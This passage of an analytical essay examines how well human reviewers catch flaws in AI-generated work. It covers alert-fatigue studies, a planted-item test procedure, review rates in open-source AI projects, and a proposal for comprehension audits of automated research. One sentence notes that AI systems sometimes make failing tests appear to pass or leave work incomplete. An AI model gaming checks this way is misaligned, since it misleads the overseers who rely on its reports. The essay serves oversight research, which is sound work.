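| Let only serious alerts interrupt | Volume | Comparison of two hospitals | Doctors accepted 29% of alerts, against 10% | Doctors may never see the milder ones |
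| Require a phone call | Low cost of passing | Randomised trial | Doctors dropped 57% of orders, against 14% | Four delayed treatments in 194 alerts |
| Require a reason | Low cost of passing | Randomised trial | Doctors dropped 25% of orders, against 28% | A few seconds per alert, for no benefit |
| Plant known threats | Rarity | Screening experiment and airport records | Better detection when threats were common | A supply of fresh, realistic fakes |
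| Change how warnings look | Repetition | Randomised experiment with students | Students rejected 76% of forbidden apps after three weeks, against 55% | Design work, and an unknown lifespan |
| Hold people accountable | Low cost of passing | Experiments with pilots and students | Fewer errors among students, no significant change among pilots | Needless refusals if people fear blame only for misses |

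Most of these tests measured how often people heeded a warning, not the catch rate. A remedy that works in a hospital may also fail for another kind of work, so an organisation that relies on an approval gate has to measure its own catch rate.

### A procedure for testing an approval gate

1. Log every request for a few weeks. Record exactly what the reviewer saw, who decided, what they answered, how long they took and how many requests they had already handled that session. Count the actions that standing rules let through without a prompt, and link each approval to any later incident or reversal.
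2. Draw about 300 approved requests at random and have an expert check them thoroughly. If none is bad, the share of bad items among approved requests is probably below 1%.
3. Write the planted items, basing them on real incidents and covering several kinds of problem, including unusual ones. Make sure that nothing happens if a reviewer approves one. Ask a careful colleague to judge each item from the prompt alone, because if the colleague can't spot the danger either, the prompt needs fixing before the reviewers do.
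4. Write an equal number of harmless items that look equally unusual. Reviewers who refuse 20% of the dangerous items and 18% of the harmless ones are hardly telling them apart.
5. Tell reviewers that tests take place but not when. Mix the items into ordinary work at a rate of about one in 100, since a higher rate would make reviewers more alert than usual.
6. Calculate the catch rate and its uncertainty, report them to the reviewers, and repeat the test with new items after any change to the gate.

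For the uncertainty, the Wilson interval works well even with small samples. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted items, the 95% interval runs between the two values of:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Planted items | Caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
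| 100 | 20 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 20% | 16% to 24% |

Fifty planted items are enough to show that a gate misses most of what it should stop, but too few to show that a remedy has worked unless the improvement is very large. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of planted items caught, a team needs about 80 items before the change and 80 after it. For a rise from 20% to 30%, it needs about 290 each time.

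The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if a few people give all of them. If five reviewers answer ten planted items each, and each person's answers have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the 50 answers are worth about 26 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 9% and 39%. Spreading the items over many reviewers and judging the gate as a whole is better than judging individuals. At one planted item per 100 requests, a person who handles 100 requests a day would need 50 working days to see 50 planted items, and the airport data suggest that even 50 is too few to rank individuals fairly.

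Once an organisation knows its catch rate, it can work out how much reviewing time it spends for each bad request stopped. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 requests a month, of which 1% are bad, and spend 15 seconds on each. If the catch rate is between 11% and 33%, they stop 11 to 33 bad requests a month and approve the other 67 to 89. The reviewing takes about 42 hours, or between 1.3 and 3.8 hours for each bad request stopped. That time is well spent if a typical bad request would wipe a customer database, but not if it would waste ten minutes.

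## What the evidence predicts for the review of automated research

In automated research, AI systems do most of the work and people direct it or approve the results. The experiments described so far tested people who approved prescriptions, X-ray images, app permissions and shell commands. None tested people who approved research, so predictions depend on how closely research resembles those settings. A research result usually takes much longer to check than a shell command, and its flaws can stay hidden for much longer.

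### What people sign off

Software changes are the most familiar output of automated research, and a person who approves one is supposed to have read it. A reviewer has to decide whether to run an experiment and whether to believe its result. The second decision requires knowing that the code measured what the researcher meant to measure and that no inconvenient runs were left out. Reviewing a written finding requires comparing its claims with the data and its references with the works they cite. Reviewing a proof requires following every step and confirming that it proves the stated theorem.

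A flaw in one output can carry over into the next. If the scoring code gives failed runs a default score, the experiment's result will be wrong, and the written finding may report that wrong result accurately. Someone who only checks the text against the numbers will miss the error.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collect figures that the leading laboratories have published about their own use of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work, and that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Anthropic used a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, on which AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad request and a person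 "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". So for about a quarter of the work, approval is a large part of what people still do.

These figures don't show how many decisions each person makes or how carefully. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

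Laboratories have partly responded by having AI do the checking too. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight.

### Review rates in open-source AI projects

Outsiders can't see the laboratories' internal review logs, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. A merged pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The researchers identified AI use from the traces that coding tools leave, such as a line crediting Claude Code. They put accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in any quarter into a separate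 group.

| Merged pull requests | Reviewed, March 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 reviewed lines, March 2024 | Comments per 1,000 reviewed lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI use | 78.0% | 78.8% | 3.90 | 1.82 |
| Trace of AI use | None found | 71.2% | None found | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 48.2% | 19.8% | 1.35 | 0.80 |

In the median month of the later period, the review rate for changes with traces of AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower than for those without. The table counts every pull request equally, so a few projects with many AI-assisted changes can dominate the average. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of active contributors, the rates for June 2026 were 78.1% with traces of AI use and 78.2% without. Reviewers in well-staffed projects apparently reviewed both kinds of change equally often. The gap seems to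 come from projects that merge many AI-assisted changes with few people to review them, rather than from a general tendency to approve AI-written changes without review.

The comparison is also less clear because many developers use AI without leaving a trace. Only 17% of pull requests showed a trace of AI use by mid-2026, so the group without one must contain a good deal of AI-written code, which would make any real difference look smaller.

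The 42 high-volume accounts had far lower review rates, and their share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. But in the 332 projects active in every period, people still reviewed 43.6% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so most of the fall in review came from other projects. Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone and drew no conclusion about whether AI wrote the code.

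Comments per line roughly halved, which Bodkin and colleagues take to suggest reduced attention. Their monthly totals show that much of this came from longer changes. In early 2024, the average reviewed change had 366 lines and drew 1.45 comments. In June 2026, the average was 603 lines and 1.10 comments for changes without a trace of AI use, and 772 lines and 1.11 comments for those with one. Comments per reviewed change therefore fell by about a quarter, with or without a trace of AI use. Some of the extra lines may not have needed reading, since the count includes automatically generated files.

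Excluding the high-volume accounts, total comments doubled between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the number of reviewed lines more than quadrupled. The company that told its engineers to double their output showed the same pattern.

### How many errors peer reviewers found before AI

Peer reviewers, the outside experts who advise journal editors on whether to publish a manuscript, caught only a small share of errors long before AI. Medical journals have tested them by planting errors in manuscripts.

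Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. According to Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), 221 replied. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. Some reviewers were randomly assigned to sign their reports and others to review without seeing the authors' names, but neither made a significant difference. One group didn't know it was in a study, and it did not perform significantly differently either. This suggests that planted-error tests can give similar results whether or not people know about them, at least for work they do at their own pace.

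Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, three test papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. The researchers had randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and the training had only slight effects. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, similarly found from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

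A catch rate of about 30% per error is less alarming for a paper with nine errors than for a paper with one. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of detecting each error, they would find at least one of the nine about 95% of the time, which might be enough to reject the paper. They would miss a single serious flaw 71% of the time. More reviewers would help, but less than if they caught errors independently, because they tend to notice the same ones. In Schroter and colleagues' study, biased randomisation was the most commonly detected error in all three papers.

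Laboratory reviewers can read the code, rerun the experiment and question the people who directed it, whereas journal reviewers usually work from the manuscript. But Schroter and colleagues' reviewers had three test papers to read over the whole study, and a laboratory reviewer may have dozens of results a week. A laboratory that relies on people reading finished write-ups shouldn't expect to catch much more than a third of the serious errors.

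### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

Mathematics shows how quickly AI systems can outpace reviewers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

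Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or about 0.4%, but this rate is a poor guide to how many contain errors, because few people could have read many of them in a day. If a specialist needed two working days for each manuscript, one person would need nearly six years to check them all. The speed of the withdrawals is encouraging because it shows that someone was checking, but it also shows that some of the checking happened after publication, when readers could already have relied on the results.

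Computer-checked proofs avoid much of this work. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Some of OpenAI's results came without such a proof, and according to Chen, the company warned that some of these might contain errors.

A reviewer of a computer-checked proof no longer has to follow the steps, but still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the claim in the paper. Mismatches can be subtle. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative, so a theorem that involves subtraction may be true in Lean but mean something different from the sentence in the paper. An author can also add a condition that no object satisfies, which makes the theorem true but applicable to nothing.

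Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading a proof, so a reviewer can give each one proper attention. The reviewer also needs to be a specialist who knows what the statement should be. Reviewers of experiments have no equivalent shortcut, because no program can certify that an experiment measured the right thing.

### How far the comparison holds

The table compares research with the two settings that have the most evidence about people dismissing or approving items.

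| | Drug alerts | Coding agents' commands | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are bad | Low for many alerts, high for a few | Around 1% | Unknown, and likely to fall |
| Size of the unit | One prescription | A line or two | Up to hundreds of code changes or agent runs |
| Delay before a mistake shows | Often days | Often seconds | Months, or it may never show |
| Cost of checking | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Hours to days |
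| Who bears the loss | The patient | Mostly the person approving | The laboratory and people who use its models |

The share of flawed results is the most important unknown. The measures that Bodkin and colleagues list from Anthropic and OpenAI include productivity, task success and how often people step in, but not how many accepted results turn out to be wrong. The share of flawed results is probably not yet low, since AI systems still sometimes leave work incomplete or make failing tests appear to pass. Frequent flaws help reviewers stay vigilant, because someone who finds one every day has a reason to keep looking. By contrast, Anthropic's testers saw one planted dangerous command in a whole session, and they refused only 13.6% of these commands. Reviewers of research should therefore do better than those testers for now, and the advantage should shrink as the systems improve.

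A person who approves ten experiments a week has less chance to become habituated than one who answers 50 prompts in a session. A larger unit of work also gives people more to disagree with, as with plans, which Claude Code users reject far more often than single commands. However, a reviewer who can reject a result for answering the wrong question can still miss an error in the code behind it. Bodkin and colleagues count anything that changes what a laboratory makes or believes as one contribution, even if it took hundreds of agent runs. A summary of that much work has to leave out most of the places where a flaw could be.

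Slow feedback makes research harder to review than any of the other settings. A developer who approves the wrong deletion may find out at once, and airport screeners learn immediately whether they caught a planted image. A flaw in the data or code used to train a model may not appear until the model is in use, if at all. Bodkin and colleagues point out that fixing it can mean retraining the model. Reviewers who never hear about their misses can't learn from them, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that their quick checks are good enough.

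Checking also takes more time per flaw caught as flaws become rarer. At a 1% flaw rate, a two-hour check that catches 80% of flaws is worthwhile only if a flaw would waste more than 250 hours of work. At 0.1%, the figure is 2,500 hours. Many flawed results would waste much less than that, because someone would drop the idea after the next experiment failed. A flaw that spoils a large training run, or hides a dangerous behaviour in a safety test, could do far more damage. Once flaws are rare, the average result probably doesn't justify a two-hour check, but some results always will.

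Reviewers don't bear most of the harm from flaws they miss. A two-hour check takes time from the reviewer's own work, while a missed flaw may harm another team, a customer or the public. In this respect, research is closer to prescribing than to coding with an agent, where developers mostly risk their own files.

### Why better systems can bring weaker review

As AI systems improve, each check finds fewer flaws, so reviewers have less reason to do it. Lijo's model of a worker who checks drafts shows how far this can go. In that model, a worker who uses time in the best way catches a share 1 − *q*₀/*q* of the defects, where *q* is the share of drafts with a defect and *q*₀ is the threshold below which checking isn't worthwhile. The share of drafts that are defective and still get through is therefore:

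*q* × *q*₀/*q* = *q*₀

This share doesn't depend on *q*, as long as *q* is above the threshold. With Lijo's illustrative values, which put the threshold at 0.85%, the results are:

| Share of drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Share of defects caught | Defective drafts that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 8.5 |
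| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

The drafts in the third row are ten times better than those in the first, but just as many defective ones get through because the worker checks less. The improvement only saves time. If the worker uses that time to approve three times as many drafts, three times as many defects get through, even if the worker isn't careless.

The model assumes that reviewers know the current defect rate, which they rarely do. They are more likely to judge it by the flaws they notice, so a reviewer who finds fewer flaws because they have started to skim may conclude that the systems have improved.

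The remaining flaws may also be harder to spot. If developers train AI systems on reviewers' judgements, the flaws that reviewers notice will tend to disappear first, leaving those that look correct. Reviewers may also lose skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers used AI while learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly faster on average.

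### Where to spend 200 hours

Suppose that a laboratory's AI systems produce 2,000 results a week, of which 20 (1%) are flawed, and that its reviewers have 200 hours a week between them. Reviewing every result for two hours would take 4,000 hours. The reviewers could instead skim every result for six minutes, or study 5% of the results for two hours each.

| How reviewers spend 200 hours | Results reviewed | Flawed results among them | Assumed catch rate | Flaws found per week |
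|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim every result | 2,000 | 20 | 14% | 2.8 |
| Study a random 5% | 100 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Study a 5% chosen to hold half the flaws | 100 | 10 | 80% | 8 |

The 14% catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment with commands, and a six-minute review of a research result might catch a larger or smaller share of flaws. Skimming would have to catch 40% of flaws to match targeted review, and peer reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' experiment caught a smaller share than that. Targeted review beats skimming if the chosen 5% of results contains more than 17.5% of the flaws, so the targeting doesn't have to be very accurate. Even so, the best of the three methods misses 12 flawed results a week.

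Random review finds the fewest flaws, but it is the only one of the three that lets reviewers estimate how many there are. If skimmers find three flaws, they may have caught 15% of 20 or 50% of six, and the count alone doesn't show which. Reviewers who thoroughly check a random sample can estimate the flaw rate by dividing the share of the sample in which they find flaws by their catch rate, which a planted-error test can measure.

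One week is too short for this, since at these rates the random sample would turn up no flaws in about 45% of weeks. After 13 weeks the reviewers would have checked 1,300 results and found about ten flaws. With an 80% catch rate, the estimated flaw rate would be about 1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. That is precise enough to notice if the rate had tripled.

A random sample also tests the targeting. If reviewers find flaws in the random results about as often as in the chosen ones, the method for choosing isn't working. A reasonable compromise is to spend 150 hours a week on chosen results and 50 on random ones. If the targeting works equally well across the chosen results, the reviewers would find about six flaws a week instead of eight, and checking 1,300 random results would take a year rather than 13 weeks.

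### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling people's understanding instead of their output. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor with access to the laboratory's code and records chooses a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible get short notice and then answer questions for about 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

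At least one team member must be able to explain each important aspect in depth, including the design, how the code behaves and the reasons for their decisions. They need only be familiar with the findings and analysis, and they don't have to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, since researchers often can't. The auditor grades the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory has to pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problems. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and require it to roll back affected releases.

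In the paper's fictional example, a team's software ranks experimental runs and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team's lead tells the auditor that the ranking excludes runs that stopped early. When asked to point to the code that does this, a colleague finds that those runs get the median score for any missing measurement, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit even though colleagues had reviewed every pull request. Ordinary review records couldn't have revealed the problem, because they show that someone approved the code but not whether anyone understood it.

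The number of audits needed follows from the share of contributions that would fail, *f*. The chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. At about 45 auditor-hours each, audits take too much time to be used to stop individual flaws, and are better suited to discovering that a laboratory has lost track of its own work.

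An audit also doesn't test whether a result is correct. In a second fictional example, an engineer reruns a test after an odd score, reports only the second result and can't justify leaving out the first. The team passes the audit because it understands what it did. Bodkin and colleagues chose this rule to give people less reason to hide mistakes. That is sensible, but a laboratory that wants to know its flaw rate still needs people to re-review results.

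Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for money or access may be lenient, so someone other than the laboratory should choose them. Staff might cram before the meeting, so they get little notice, and auditors ask what they knew when they approved the work. To avoid scapegoating individuals, the proposal makes understanding a collective responsibility and forbids retaliation. Competitive pressure is the hardest objection to answer, because a competing laboratory can weaken a voluntary check whenever it becomes inconvenient. Bodkin and colleagues concede that external rules would be the strongest protection.

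They also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, citing the experiment with professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. That experiment is weak support, since making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. An audit may work better because it asks people to explain a particular piece of work, but no laboratory has tried it. The proposed trial might not settle the matter either, because if auditors found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well or the audit might be bad at detecting gaps. To tell which, the organisers could have some volunteers present work they had only skimmed and count how many of those volunteers the auditors failed.

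A more basic disagreement is whether the person approving needs to understand the work at all. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without understanding meaningless. This seems too strong for a computer-checked proof, since a mathematician who has read the formal statement has good reason to accept the theorem without following the proof. Their claim is more persuasive for experiments, where the alternative is usually to trust another AI system's review. They would accept that only with strong evidence that such review is adequate, and that evidence seems hard to get unless people re-review a sample of the results.

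### Five predictions

Evidence from other settings supports five predictions about people who approve automated research. Any of them could be wrong, and a laboratory could find out from its own records or tests.

1. Reviewers will make about the same number of comments and objections each week however much work arrives, so each result will get fewer. A laboratory would refute this if its results per reviewer doubled and the number of comments per result didn't fall.
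2. Reviewers who spend minutes on each result will catch less than a third of planted serious flaws. This would be wrong if they caught 45 or more out of 100, because the 95% interval would then lie entirely above a third.
3. As AI systems improve, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the flaws that remain. To test this, a laboratory would need planted flaws of constant difficulty and regular random re-review. The prediction fails if the flaw rate halves and reviewers still catch as large a share of the planted flaws as before.
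4. Requiring a signature or a typed justification will not noticeably raise the catch rate. The closest evidence is that signing reports made no significant difference to peer reviewers, and that making doctors give a reason didn't lead them to drop more risky orders. A randomised comparison in which reviewers who had to sign or justify their approvals caught clearly more planted flaws would refute it.
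5. When mathematicians correct a computer-checked result, the fault will nearly always be in the formal statement, its definitions or the description in words. Several corrections that traced the fault to a false step that the proof checker had accepted would refute this, and would remove the main reason for letting reviewers skip the proof.
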